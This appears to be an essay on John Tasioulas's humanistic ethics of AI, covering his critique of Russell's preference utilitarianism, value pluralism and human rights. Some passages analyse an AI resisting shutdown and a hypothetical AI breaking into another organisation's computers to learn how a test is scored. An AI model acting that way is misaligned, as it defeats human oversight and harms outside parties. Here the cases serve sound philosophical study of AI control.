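# John Tasioulas on the ethics of AI: humanism, dignity and human rights

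## Who John Tasioulas is and what he means by ethics

John Tasioulas is a Greek-Australian moral and legal philosopher who writes on human rights, punishment, international law and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2020 he became the first director of the Institute for Ethics in AI at the University of Oxford. He thinks people should judge AI against a wide range of human values. He opposes the idea, which he considers widespread among computer scientists and economists, that acting rightly means satisfying as many preferences as possible. Human rights are a recurring theme in his work, and people often call his approach human-rights-based, but he denies that human rights or any other single concept can unify all of AI ethics.

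Tasioulas came to AI fairly late. After degrees in philosophy and law at Melbourne, he wrote an Oxford doctorate on moral relativism under the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He then taught at Glasgow, Oxford, University College London and King's College London, and advised the World Bank on human rights. The publications listed on his University of Oxford faculty profile, *John Tasioulas*, mostly concern human rights and law until 2019. He had long argued that a human right is a moral right that every person has simply as a human being, and that human rights law can get such rights wrong. He makes the same criticism of AI guidelines that start from human rights law. He had also written about mercy in punishment, and in his work on AI he uses mercy as an example of a value to which nobody has a right.

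### The Institute

The Institute for Ethics in AI, part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, began with a £150 million gift to the university in 2019 from Stephen A. Schwarzman, chairman and chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone. The gift was for a new building to house nearly all of the university's humanities departments, and the plan included the Institute. The Institute now puts his gifts at £185 million. The University of Oxford's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI* names a founding team of seven philosophers, including Tasioulas and two doctoral students who had yet to start.

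In an interview with Pickles (2020), *John Tasioulas on Ethics in AI*, Tasioulas argued that philosophers should contribute to AI ethics, citing bioethics as both a model and a warning. Its leading figures drew on deep training in moral and political philosophy, whereas much of what he heard about AI ethics was corporate-governance language and buzzwords. He also objected to treating the law as the standard, because one can always ask whether an existing law is acceptable, and because people need more than legal rules to live well. He noted that philosophers had helped with government reports on censorship, IVF and gambling, but none had taken part in the recent House of Lords report on AI.

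Two years later, in *Interview with John Tasioulas* on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, he also complained that English-language philosophy tends to lapse into scientism, roughly the assumption that the methods of natural science can settle every serious question. He wanted classics, history and literature to correct this. He thought nobody could credibly be an ethical expert on medicine, warfare and the arts all at once, and that philosophers have no political authority to decide public questions, though they can hope to improve citizens' debate about them.

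Tasioulas left the directorship in September 2025. The Institute for Ethics in AI announced in *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director of the Institute for Ethics in AI* that Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher of ethics and mind, would serve as interim director for 12 months. The notice is undated, but DLD's *Edward Harcourt*, a speaker page for a Munich conference in January 2026, already lists him as interim director. By August 2026 the Institute's staff list, *Institute team*, gave his title as director, without "interim", and no longer included Tasioulas. The faculty profile describes Tasioulas as Professor of Ethics and Legal Philosophy, but it also still lists him as the Institute's director, so it is weak evidence for his present post.

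### Two questions

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) describes ethics as part of ordinary thought before it is an academic subject. Everyone who makes choices is answering, usually without noticing, the questions of what makes a human life go well and what people owe to others. He counts animals, and perhaps nature itself, among those others. The first question is about what philosophers call well-being, and the second is about morality, which covers obligations and rights.

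In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture at Windsor Castle, Tasioulas (2023) gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy a social robot to keep an elderly mother company. The buyer needs some view of what a good old age consists of and what a child owes a parent. The first question includes whether pleasant conversation is enough or whether it matters that somebody is really listening. A government deciding whether to ban facial recognition faces the same two questions on a larger scale. Facts about the technology are relevant to both questions but are not enough to answer them.

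Utilitarianism answers both questions at once. The version Tasioulas has in mind goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham. It holds that a person's well-being consists in pleasure or satisfied preferences, and that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone equally. The variant that adds up preferences is called preference utilitarianism.

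His alternative, which he calls humanistic ethics, starts from human capacities and interests and draws on the humanities to understand them. The most important of these capacities is rational autonomy, the ability to step back from one's inclinations or from what society approves, weigh the reasons, and choose and act on the resulting judgment. Someone can have many preferences satisfied without using that ability. He uses "human dignity" to mean the inherent worth of each human being, which he ties closely to rational autonomy.

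### Three ways of shrinking ethics

Tasioulas thinks that people debating AI in public often have a narrower idea of ethics than he does, reducing it to fairness, personal conduct, or norms that nobody enforces.

Fairness, in the sense used here, concerns how some people fare compared with others. A facial recognition system that works badly on darker skin is unfair, and so is a CV-screening program that marks women down because it learned from years of sexist hiring. Tasioulas regards such cases as vitally important, but comparing groups will not reveal a wrong done to all of them equally. Engineers could make the recognition system identify everyone equally well without settling whether anyone should use it at all, given people's rights to privacy. It may also be disrespectful to have a machine rank job applicants, even if it treats men and women alike.

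Reducing ethics to personal conduct leaves out institutions. Tasioulas suggests that effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money or careers will do the most good, is arguably an example. Against this reduction he cites Plato, who tried to understand justice in the soul by looking at justice in the city. A more serious opponent is John Rawls, the American political philosopher, who held that reasonable people disagree so deeply about ethical truth that nobody should use claims about it as premises in political justification. Tasioulas answers that how to respond to such disagreement, and what respect for it requires, are themselves ethical questions. That is true, but Rawls could agree, since a state might have a moral reason to keep contested moral doctrines out of its justifications. Tasioulas acknowledges that he cannot pursue the controversy in a short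 essay.

Reducing ethics to unenforced norms is what makes his audiences suspicious. Tasioulas says that when he lectures on AI ethics, listeners often assume he wants technology companies to regulate themselves. He blames the companies, which have published codes of abstract principles and hired in-house ethicists to ward off legislation. He thinks critics who then dismiss "ethics" as a corporate fig leaf have accepted the companies' definition of the word. He defines ethics so that it underlies every form of regulation, since a legislature that bans a product is also making a judgment about what people owe to each other.

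In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tasioulas distinguishes the law, social morality, and the judgment of individuals and organisations. By social morality he means the standards that people absorb from childhood and uphold by criticism. The law need not forbid everything that is wrong. There may be strong moral reasons for an adult not to use a sex robot, for example, while respect for autonomy requires the law to permit it. Society may still have good reason to frown on the practice, and legislators might then restrict where shops can sell the robots, as they do with cigarettes. Tasioulas counts all of this as ethics, including the decision to leave people free.

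### Crawford on power

Kate Crawford, founder of the AI Now Institute and author of *Atlas of AI* (2021), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Tasioulas quotes, she urges readers to "focus less on ethics and more on power" because, she argues, designers invariably build AI to amplify the forms of power it serves.

Much can be said for this. A company can publish principles, hire ethicists and correct the bias in its products without giving up any control over who builds the systems, who owns the data and who has to live with the results. Whoever has that control also decides which principles count and when a product has met them. Most people who object to a hiring algorithm already know roughly what is wrong with it but have no means of stopping it, and more discussion of fairness won't give them one. Tasioulas accepts much of this diagnosis. He writes that a small group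 of technology giants accounts for most of the investment in AI research and sets its moral tone, and that elites choose the values in AI systems with little democratic control.

Tasioulas replies that anyone who follows Crawford's advice is doing ethics, because she wants to examine power by reference to equality, justice and democracy. Equality and justice are ethical values, and democracy needs a defence in terms of such values. This seems right as a point about concepts. A court and a data broker both have power, and we can't tell which to worry about without some view of what makes power legitimate.

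But Crawford could accept all that and keep her advice, because it can also be read as a call to put less effort into principles and more into ownership and law. Whether that is good advice depends on what changes the behaviour of companies and governments, which the reply does not address.

It also doesn't address the suspicion that money shapes which ethical questions people ask. A critic could raise this about Tasioulas's own work. The head of an investment firm paid for the Institute's home, and *John Tasioulas*, a profile by the defence think tank RUSI, records that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive, funded his project on humanistic ethics with Hélène Landemore of Yale. He gives a partial answer in the Blog of the APA, where he says the Institute's members hold established posts and do not live on short-term grants. That protects individual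 researchers but doesn't show that the field as a whole is free of financial pressure.

The reply also depends on Crawford caring about justice. In the same interview, Tasioulas argues against cynics who think that ethical disagreements are only power struggles in which reason plays no part. Pointing out that justice is an ethical value will not persuade them, because they never claimed to be defending justice.

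### Sorting the questions: the case of a care robot

If ethics is this broad, someone assessing a particular machine needs a way to sort the questions. In *First Steps*, Tasioulas proposes five headings whose initials spell FIRST: functionality, inherent significance, rights and responsibilities, side-effects, and threats. The paper's scattered remarks about care and companion robots together make a fair test of the scheme. One such robot might help an old man wash and keep him company.

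Functionality has a moral side. The robot must serve a worthwhile goal reliably and efficiently, and it must not violate moral norms as it works. A robot that bathes the man well but sends video of the bathroom to an advertiser does not count as functional. Tasioulas thinks the stakes in driving, diagnosis or sentencing may require a machine to match or beat ordinary human performance, while adequate performance may be enough for companionship. He also warns against comparing the machine with an ideal carer. If no human carer is available, it would be perverse to refuse the man a mediocre robot because a good nurse would be better.

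Inherent significance concerns whether it matters in itself that a machine does the job rather than a person. Sometimes this favours the machine, since the man may find a robot's help in the bath less embarrassing. A robot is harder to justify as a companion, because friends value each other as ends and are free to return affection or withhold it. The robot is an instrument in a role that belongs to a person, even if it improves the man's mood. Tasioulas compares someone who prefers robot friends to a middle-aged man whose best friend is still his teddy bear. He does not turn this into a rule, since a robot may be the only company some people can get, and their choice may deserve respect even if the relationship is a poor one.

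Tasioulas considers two questions under rights and responsibilities: whether the robot has any moral status, and who must answer for it if it drops the man. He doubts that it has moral status because it is an artefact that exists for human ends. The law could make the robot a legal person, as it does with companies, but manufacturers might then use this to avoid responsibility. The side-effects include lost jobs for care workers and a slower change in manners, if people who spend their days with machines that exist to please them begin to treat other people the same way. The threats come from outsiders, who might hack the robot or use it to spy.

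The scheme has no weights, so two people could agree on every entry and still disagree about whether to buy the robot. Tasioulas also deliberately leaves out who should decide, setting aside transparency and democratic accountability as "second-order" questions. This is awkward, because Crawford would begin with those questions. By 2022, Tasioulas had moved procedures and participation to the centre of his ethics.

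In his 2019 paper, Tasioulas placed general AI, meaning machines with a broad range of human intellectual abilities, in the very remote future at best. That timescale is no longer reliable. This matters most for rights and responsibilities, because he allows that machines close to human rational autonomy would have a case for a moral status comparable to ours.

### The rival views

Tasioulas criticises Stuart Russell more than any other scientist. He reads Russell, who is now a senior fellow of the Institute's Accelerator Fellowship Programme, as assuming that the right act is whatever best fulfils human preferences. This view is attractive because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight and gives engineers a definite goal. Others judge automated decisions by their results, and see little reason to insist on a human judge if an algorithm can sentence offenders with less bias and less random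 variation. Tasioulas reads Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein as leaning this way in their book *Noise* (2021).

A third camp would make human rights the framework for AI. Human rights protect individuals even when overriding their interests would produce more total benefit, and they are backed by treaties and courts. The European Commission based its 2019 ethics guidelines on them. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on AI and human rights without a vote. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* describes it as the Council's first on the subject. A state can support such a resolution without thinking that human rights cover all of AI ethics.

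Tasioulas treats human rights as only one part of ethics. He agrees that individuals have rights that limit what may be done to maximise the total good. But AI also damages the environment in ways that matter apart from any human interest, and mercy and solidarity matter even though nobody can claim them as a right. In his broader ethics, there are many values, how people reach a decision matters as well as its outcome, and those who live with AI have a share in deciding what to do with it.

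## Maximising preferences or weighing many values

### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, turned to preferences to address the problem of controlling AI. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and let the machine find the best way to achieve it. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, argues that this becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable, because people can rarely state everything they care about. A capable machine with an incomplete objective will pursue that objective regardless of what was left out. It will also resist attempts to switch it off, since it can't achieve the objective while off.

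Russell wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. They should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Most of the safety comes from the uncertainty. A machine that is sure of its objective has a reason to stop somebody from switching it off, whereas an uncertain machine has a reason to let them, because the attempt is evidence that it was about to do something they don't want.

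Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes the mathematics as an "assistance game". In the simplest version, a human knows the reward function, which gives each outcome a number. The robot has to maximise that number without access to the function, so it assigns a probability to each candidate function and revises the probabilities as it observes the human's actions. Researchers can prove that, under certain assumptions about the starting probabilities, the robot will not, on average, leave the human worse off. They can also prove that a robot uncertain about the reward function never does worse, by its own estimate, by letting the human switch it off.

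Maximising preferences attracts engineers partly because they don't have to decide what is good. Russell says that "putting in values" is the mistake to avoid, and he imagines a machine that learns a separate preference model for each of the billions of people on Earth. When people's preferences conflict, he starts by counting everyone equally. Tasioulas sees the moral appeal, and adds that Bentham hoped a calculation would leave less room for "sinister interests" to bias judgments about the general welfare.

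Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, write that earlier utilitarians took adding preferences up for granted until the economist John Harsanyi gave compelling arguments for it. Suppose each person's preferences are coherent enough for a utility function *U* to represent them, and so are those of a machine that acts on everyone's behalf. Suppose also that the machine is indifferent between two outcomes whenever every person is. Harsanyi proved that the machine must then be maximising a weighted sum, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ. Giving everyone the same weight requires a further argument from impartiality. The proof also assumes that everybody has the same factual beliefs, which, as Russell remarks, isn't true even of siblings.

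### The arena

Tasioulas's main objection to adding up preferences is that it can override people's rights. In his example, it would justify feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans enjoyed watching.

Suppose that one victim loses 1,000 units of preference satisfaction by dying and that each spectator gains one. The killing lowers the total with 999 spectators, leaves it unchanged with 1,000, and raises it by one with 1,001. With 1,001 spectators, preference utilitarianism therefore requires the killing if the alternative is to send everyone home. Yet the 1,001 units are a sum of brief thrills, and no spectator gains anything like what the victim loses.

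A defender might reply that nobody can compare one person's units of utility with another's. Russell takes this worry seriously, but he thinks such comparisons are meaningful and that people's scales don't usually differ by very large factors. His approach depends on these comparisons, because a machine can't add up utilities that have no common scale.

Russell has a better answer to a similar case. Critics say a utilitarian would kill one person for their organs to save five others, and he replies that such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone. In the arena, suppose 200 other people fear that they will be next and lose five units each. That adds 1,000 units to the total loss, so it would now take 2,001 spectators to justify the killing. But a crowd can be that large, and if the victims come from a small, despised sect, most Romans have nothing to fear.

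Rule-based versions of utilitarianism have the same weakness. Russell borrows John Stuart Mill's comparison with sailors, who go to sea with their calculations already done. People and machines with limited time may likewise do more good by obeying "never kill the innocent" than by working out each case afresh. This explains why one should distrust clever arguments for exceptions. But it protects the victim only as long as the rule is useful, and a rule that allowed killings only in licensed arenas might produce a higher total.

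The most direct reply is to leave some preferences out. Harsanyi refused to count sadism, envy, resentment and malice, and Russell says that designers may reasonably put a cautious "thumb on the scales of justice". This works for a spectator who wants the victim to suffer, but it's less clear that it works for one who likes the noise and drama and would be just as happy if the victim were a convincing actor. Russell distinguishes people who want others to be worse off from people who are merely selfish, and this spectator seems merely selfish. Designers would have to exclude his preference too, and the obvious reason is that the victim has a right not to die for his entertainment.

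Russell seems willing to say something like this. In *Human-Compatible AI*, an article for *Noema*, the magazine he edits, Gardels quotes Russell as saying that a person's right to life trumps someone else's religious belief "every time", if the belief requires killing that person. This is the right answer, but it doesn't come from adding up preferences. The arena example therefore refutes the simple sum but not Russell's full view, because that view relies on moral judgments that the sum can't supply.

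### Which preferences deserve respect

Tasioulas also thinks that many preferences are poor guides to what is good for the person who has them. They may rest on false information, express racism or sexism, or be adaptations to oppression.

False information is the easiest of these for Russell to deal with. For him, a person's preference is what they would choose after watching two films, each showing in full a life they might lead. Someone who takes a job because of a false advertisement therefore doesn't prefer that job. He also allows that people can be wrong about what they like, as when someone who has always avoided durian, a smelly fruit, tries it and finds it sublime.

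Preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances are a harder problem. A woman who grew up hearing that education is wasted on girls might watch both films and still choose the life without it. She has the facts, but her upbringing has shaped what she wants. Russell himself writes that culture and propaganda mould people's preferences to comply with existing power structures. He suggests that machines could learn how people are willing to have their preferences changed, for example by travel, debate or quiet reflection. But the woman's upbringing may have taught her to distrust all three. To say that reflection improves preferences and indoctrination corrupts them, one needs a view of good reasoning that doesn't rest on her preferences alone.

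Russell himself uses a Roman example, saying that sensible people today wouldn't want to copy the preferences of second-century Rome, with its gladiators and slaves. He concludes that machines must keep up as preferences change. Taken literally, though, his principles require machines to serve the preferences that living people have now. A machine built in second-century Rome would have served the Romans' preferences, perhaps excluding the sadistic ones, until those preferences changed.

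The objection about well-being is less decisive. Tasioulas imagines a government putting a happiness drug in the water supply. Everyone would feel satisfied, but they would have done nothing, and he thinks a good life consists largely in succeeding at worthwhile pursuits. Russell can agree with much of this. His hypothetical robot doesn't carry its owner, Harriet, to the top of Everest, because she wants the challenge of climbing it. Preferences in his sense can include achievement, friendship and the wish not to live on drugs. The two views differ about someone who watches both films and prefers the drugged life. Russell's view implies that this life is better for that person, while Tasioulas would say they have chosen badly. Many readers will side with Tasioulas, but a committed defender of preferences can accept the result.

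### Is Tasioulas fair to Russell?

Tasioulas is wrong to write that the contestable nature of preference utilitarianism "does not really register" in *Human Compatible*. In a section called "Challenges to utilitarianism", Russell discusses G. E. Moore's imagined world containing nothing but pleasure and Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a person who enjoys everything so intensely that others should hand over all they have. He admits that he has no solution to Derek Parfit's argument that adding up happiness seems to favour a vast population with lives barely worth living, and he tells AI researchers to follow these debates carefully. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a paper that rejects the preference approach, credits Russell with noting several of its difficulties.

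Tasioulas also says that the question of what people ought to prefer appears only in the book's last few pages. But Russell spends several pages on it in the second-to-last chapter, including whether schools should try to make people more altruistic.

Another objection fails because Russell is writing about machines. Drawing on his mentor James Griffin, Tasioulas calls it a double fantasy that people could calculate the best option for everyone and then sacrifice their own interests to it. This is a good objection to utilitarianism as a way for people to live. But Russell says that humans, unlike machines, have individual rights that may conflict with a duty to serve others. His machines would give up their existence to save a human life, which he doesn't ask of people.

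Tasioulas is more accurate about the book's default assumptions. Russell starts by adding up preferences and treats the counterexamples as loopholes for somebody to close. He also says it is incoherent to object to consequentialism, the view that results determine what is right, on the grounds that it would have undesirable consequences. This overlooks objections like the one in the arena example, where a critic can agree that the killing produces the highest total and still say that it wrongs the victim.

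### Several values and no single score

Tasioulas names three main features of his humanistic ethics: pluralism, procedures and participation. Pluralism is the most direct challenge to Russell. Tasioulas counts achievement, understanding, friendship and play among the elements of well-being, and justice, fairness, charity and the common good among the elements of morality. He thinks no single concept can replace this list, including human rights and the "trustworthiness" that many AI guidelines favour. Trustworthiness means that people can rely on a system to respect other values, so someone must first specify those values.

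Russell told Gardels that adding up utilities already gives pluralists what they want. A machine would reflect supposedly communitarian values if its action affected only Chinese people, and supposed individualism if it affected only Americans. His answer deals with differences between people, but Tasioulas is more concerned with conflicts within a single decision, which can arise even if everyone affected has the same values.

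His example is choosing an occupation. Teaching may be better for a given person than surgery, but there may still be no single best occupation for her, only several that are no worse than any other, although they aren't equally good. This is incommensurability, and philosophers have a test for it that Tasioulas does not use in the essay. Someone with gifts for both teaching and surgery might judge that neither career is better for her. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to the teaching job, such as slightly smaller classes, would make teaching better. But she may well still judge that neither is better, which would mean that they weren't equally good to begin with.

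A single score can't represent her view. If a higher score means "better", and neither teaching nor surgery is better, both must have the same score, say 70. The improved teaching job is better than the old one, so it must score higher, say 71. But then it also scores higher than surgery, which would make it better than surgery, and she denies that. The same contradiction arises with any numbers. This also matters for Harsanyi's proof, which needs a utility function for each person before it can add them together.

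Russell would probably say that she doesn't know her own mind yet. He describes a school-leaver who can't choose between becoming a librarian and becoming a coal miner, and puts her hesitation down to ignorance about her tastes, the world and how each career would turn out. If she could watch films of both futures, she would either prefer one or be indifferent. That explains many hesitations, including some that look like incommensurability. But Russell's definition of preference allows only those two results, so it rules out incommensurability, which is the case in dispute. People who have done both jobs for years can still find that neither was better and that a small pay rise in one wouldn't have settled it. Their experience favours Tasioulas, though it is hard to prove that they weren't overlooking something.

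Algorithms can still be useful when values are incommensurable. An algorithm could score each option on several values, try every reasonable weighting, and reject an option only if another beats it under all of them. Suppose the reasonable weights for understanding run from 40 to 60 per cent, and relief of suffering gets the rest.

| Option | Understanding | Relief of suffering | Total at 40% | Total at 60% |
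|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Teaching, smaller classes | 9.1 | 4 | 6.04 | 7.06 |
| Surgery | 4 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Library research | 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

The program would reject library research and the ordinary teaching job, because teaching smaller classes consistently ranks above both. It would return surgery and teaching smaller classes, and leave the choice to her. Tasioulas thinks this freedom is valuable in itself, since people develop their characters partly by choosing among options that reason leaves open.

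A machine of Russell's kind could also use a range of possible weights, but it would treat them as guesses about one true answer. Russell notes that when a machine can learn nothing more about the objective, it can average over the possibilities and maximise the result. At 50 per cent, surgery and ordinary teaching both score 6.5 and the improved teaching job scores 6.55, so the machine picks the improved teaching job because of its class sizes. Asking her first won't help if she has no ranking to report. But somebody has to choose the values, scores and range of weights in the other program too. Those are ethical choices, and a list of acceptable options can hide them as easily as a single number can.

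### Alignment research without preferences

Some people who work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, now also reject preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a group of views on which a machine serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and a machine serving many should do the same for their combined preferences. The paper argues against treating preferences as basic, whether as facts about people, as a way of knowing what they value, or as a standard for what machines should do. It also says that the field's dominant practice had yet to take account of such criticism. This gives some support to Tasioulas's suspicion that preference utilitarianism is close to a default among leading figures in AI, though he was wrong about how much Russell had noticed.

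*Constructive Alignment* (2026) focuses on how preferences change. Someone may want to keep scrolling tonight and also to finish a degree this year, so a system told to satisfy their preferences needs a way to decide whether the immediate or the longer-term one takes priority. The system also helps create preferences, because people form them while interacting with it. If satisfaction is the only measure, a system that respects its users can score no better than one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

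Russell had made a related point in 2019, arguing that social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks do so partly by changing users' tastes, since predictable people are easier to serve. Tasioulas can appeal to rational autonomy to explain why this is wrong, because the user never gets to step back and judge the new desire. But one can accept this criticism without accepting Tasioulas's list of goods. A researcher might want machines to protect people's ability to form their own preferences without having a view on whether friendship is better than scrolling.

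### Two meanings of intelligence

For Russell, intelligence in both people and machines is skill at reaching goals, whatever those goals are. He supports this by quoting Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Tasioulas draws instead on the Greek idea of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which includes judging whether a goal is worth pursuing and whether the means are acceptable. He points out that a serial killer could be flawlessly intelligent by Russell's definition, and so could a machine that exterminated humanity because this was the most efficient way to make more paper clips. He asks why we should call a machine superintelligent if it is too obtuse to see what is wrong with that.

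This is reassuring only if there are objective values, a machine brilliant at science and strategy would discover them, and it would then act on them. The serial killer is a problem for the last assumption, because a person can know that murder is wrong and commit it anyway. Tasioulas could say that such a person lacks practical wisdom, but that would not make the person less dangerous.

Changing the definition of "intelligence" to include wisdom doesn't remove the danger. Russell's machine would then be merely clever, but a clever machine can still break into computers or outwit the people trying to stop it. Suppose an AI system taking a test breaks into another organisation's computers to find out how the test is scored. If the plan works, the system may be highly intelligent by Russell's definition but not by Tasioulas's, because a break-in is an unacceptable way to find out about a test.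 The organisation suffers the same harm under either definition.

Russell and Tasioulas are closer here than their definitions suggest. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the means-end definition is reasonable for humans, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but that applying it to machines was a mistake. A society could build machines that pursue human ends, as Russell wants, while its members think harder about which ends are worth having, as Tasioulas wants.

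### General AI

In 2022 Tasioulas thought it seriously doubtful that general AI would arrive in the foreseeable future. He also thought that discussing it often distracted people from the narrow systems already in use, such as facial recognition. Many informed people then shared his doubt about timing. Russell, who worried much more about general AI, wrote in the same issue of *Daedalus* that it was not close, and that language systems had a brittle and often parrot-like understanding of what they read.

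AI has advanced very quickly since both judgments were made, and by late 2026 neither was a reliable guide to how far off general AI might be.

Tasioulas's case against maximising preferences doesn't depend on his forecast, since the problems in the examples of the arena and the two careers are the same for a weak machine as for a strong one. The forecast did support his decision to put off asking what dignity intelligent machines might have, a question he called "highly speculative" in 2022, but there is now much less reason to wait.

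## Human rights, dignity and democratic participation

### What makes something a human right

Adding up preferences can't explain why the victim in the arena had a right not to die for a crowd's amusement. Tasioulas starts his explanation with duties, arguing in *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law* (2019) that the content of a right is the set of duties other people have because of it. He holds that a human right exists when something about every human being is important enough to put others under a duty to each of them.

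A duty binds people whether or not they feel like fulfilling it, and it usually defeats competing reasons. The comfort of staying in bed can outweigh a vague plan to get up early, but not a promise to attend a morning meeting. People who break a duty without justification or excuse do wrong, and others can fairly blame them. Where a duty corresponds to a right, people owe it to a particular person, who can resent the breach. Someone who loses a job to a better candidate suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged them.

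Tasioulas grounds human rights in both universal interests and human dignity. He defines an interest as anything that makes a person's life go better in some respect, such as health, friendship, knowledge or play, whether or not the person wants it. He treats dignity as a status that all human beings share equally, rather than as another ingredient of a good life. Torture, for example, harms its victim's interests by causing pain, ruining health and damaging the capacity for decisions and close relationships, and it does this to someone equal in status to the torturer.

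Some philosophers think interests are the wrong foundation for human rights. They argue that anyone who cares about interests should be willing to torture one innocent person to save three others from torture. Tasioulas replies in *On the Foundations of Human Rights* (2015) that morality can rest on interests without requiring people to maximise the total fulfilment of interests. He is right, but this shows only that a defender of interests may refuse to torture the one person, not why she should refuse. The reason is presumably the victim's equal status, so the explanation depends heavily on what that status is.

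The same paper sets out a test for whether a proposed human right exists. Let X be whatever the right would secure:

1. In a given historical period, having X serves at least one basic interest of every human being.
2. For each person, that interest is important enough, other things being equal, to justify imposing duties on others.
3. Those duties are feasible, given fairly fixed facts about human nature and social life at the time.
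4. So everyone in that period has a right to X.

Most proposals pass the first step easily, and the disputes are over the next two. Tasioulas also requires that the duties not be too burdensome and that they generally fit with other rights. A racist's distress at treating people equally doesn't count as a burden, because otherwise one person's rights would depend on another's vices. He gives no formula for deciding when a burden is too great.

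### Facial recognition, step by step

Tasioulas mentions facial recognition as a privacy question but does not analyse it. If a city's police wanted cameras in the shopping streets to identify every passer-by and record where each one went, X would be the ability to walk through town without the police compiling such a record.

People who know that the police can look up their movements may stay away from a union meeting, a clinic or a lover's flat. Tasioulas also warns that this kind of monitoring discourages citizens from taking part in democratic politics.

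The next step is to ask whether one person's interest is enough to impose a duty on the police. The shoppers' interests are not added together, so the answer is the same in a village as in a capital. A record of one afternoon might not be serious enough to create that duty, but a permanent, searchable record of everyone's movements probably is, because it gives officials power over anyone they later come to dislike.

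Police forces managed without such records until recently, so a duty not to compile them is feasible. But it would leave some crimes unsolved, and the victims have rights too. A total ban on matching faces might therefore fail the test that a narrower duty passes. Under the narrower duty, the police could search the footage for a named kidnapper if a judge gave permission and they deleted everyone else's data.

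Tasioulas's account of conflicts between rights helps with the harder cases. The kidnapper falls under an exception and has no complaint, in the same way that justly imprisoning a murderer doesn't breach the right to liberty. If the police scan a whole station to stop an imminent bombing, they infringe the travellers' rights for a good reason, and may owe them an apology or even compensation. If they sell the record to advertisers, they violate the right.

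Under the European doctrine of proportionality, a court would treat nearly any setback to privacy as an interference. It would then ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, works, does as little harm as possible and is reasonable overall. Tasioulas objects that this turns rights back into interests. He cites Mattias Kumm, a defender of the doctrine, who concedes that merely holding a right gives a person rather little. This is a fair criticism of proportionality as an account of what rights are. But for a judge dealing with police cameras, the doctrine has the advantage of making the police justify each scan openly. On Tasioulas's approach, whoever drafts the exceptions has to weigh much the same considerations, possibly out of public view.

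### Moral rights and legal rights

Tasioulas thinks the main purpose of international human rights law is to give effect to moral human rights, where that is appropriate, by giving every individual the same legal rights. Not every moral human right should become a legal one. A fair division of housework, for example, may be a matter of human rights, but courts shouldn't enforce it. The law can also create rights that aren't moral rights themselves when they help to protect moral rights. One could defend a legal right to inspect a register of police cameras in this way, even if nobody has a moral right to such a register.

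The philosopher Allen Buchanan denies that a legal human right needs a matching moral right. *International Human Rights Law and Mirrors*, a commentary for the European Society of International Law, argues instead that the reasons behind legal duties should match moral reasons that people already have. The camera register suggests that the dispute is narrower than it looks. Tasioulas can accept a legal right without a matching moral right as long as it ultimately serves some moral right, whereas Buchanan would let it serve other goals, such as a decent minimum of welfare.

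Tasioulas objects that existing human rights law confuses rights with interests. A UN committee interprets the right to health so broadly that it includes education, work and freedom from torture. Torture does damage health, but a right that includes most other rights is no longer distinct from them. The committee also requires states to produce immediately a national health strategy that even the richest countries would struggle to produce. Tasioulas expects people who hear of such rights but never see them fulfilled to become cynical about human rights in general.

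### Should human rights be the framework for AI?

Human rights law has advantages that no philosophical theory can offer, including courts and signatories, and Tasioulas lists several of these advantages. It provides a public text that people can accept while disagreeing about the reasons for it. For example, two governments that disagree about why privacy matters can still be bound by the same privacy clause. The law can also settle disputed interpretations, draw lines that morality leaves vague, and sometimes enforce the result. It identifies who must act, mainly states.

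Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored the Human Rights Council's Resolution 63/15 on AI in October 2026. Writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI, the legal scholar Yuval Shany explains that its preamble treats privacy, free expression, participation in public affairs and decent labour standards as at risk, and calls for states and businesses to assess the effects of their systems. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

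A Council resolution doesn't bind states as a treaty does. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it once it is in force. But each state can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other measures. This choice makes it less clear who has which duties in the private sector, which builds most AI.

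The agreement behind such texts may also be shallow, even when a resolution is adopted without a vote. In *Are Human Rights Anything More than Legal Conventions?*, Tasioulas (2017) raised the worry that people with clashing values can all appeal to human rights because they mean different things by the term.

Treaties also have mixed effects. Tasioulas cites Beth Simmons's finding that they do the most good in states that are moderately democratic or moving towards democracy. Andrew Guzman and Katerina Linos found that some high-performing states did worse after joining, and that criminal defendants in the United Kingdom were among those harmed. Tasioulas suspects that Guzman and Linos exaggerate, because they count setbacks to people's interests as losses of rights. But if they are right, a country with strict rules on facial recognition might relax them to match a weaker treaty.

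Tasioulas's main objection is that human rights leave too much out. If a data centre drains a wetland, neighbours who depend on the water could appeal to the human right to a healthy environment, which the resolution mentions. If nobody lives nearby, it is hard to find a human right at stake, but the loss still matters. Residents of a care home have a right not to suffer neglect, but they also hope for patience and kindness, which go beyond their rights, as do mercy and solidarity. If all these things were called human rights, the term would no longer pick out claims that resist trade-offs.

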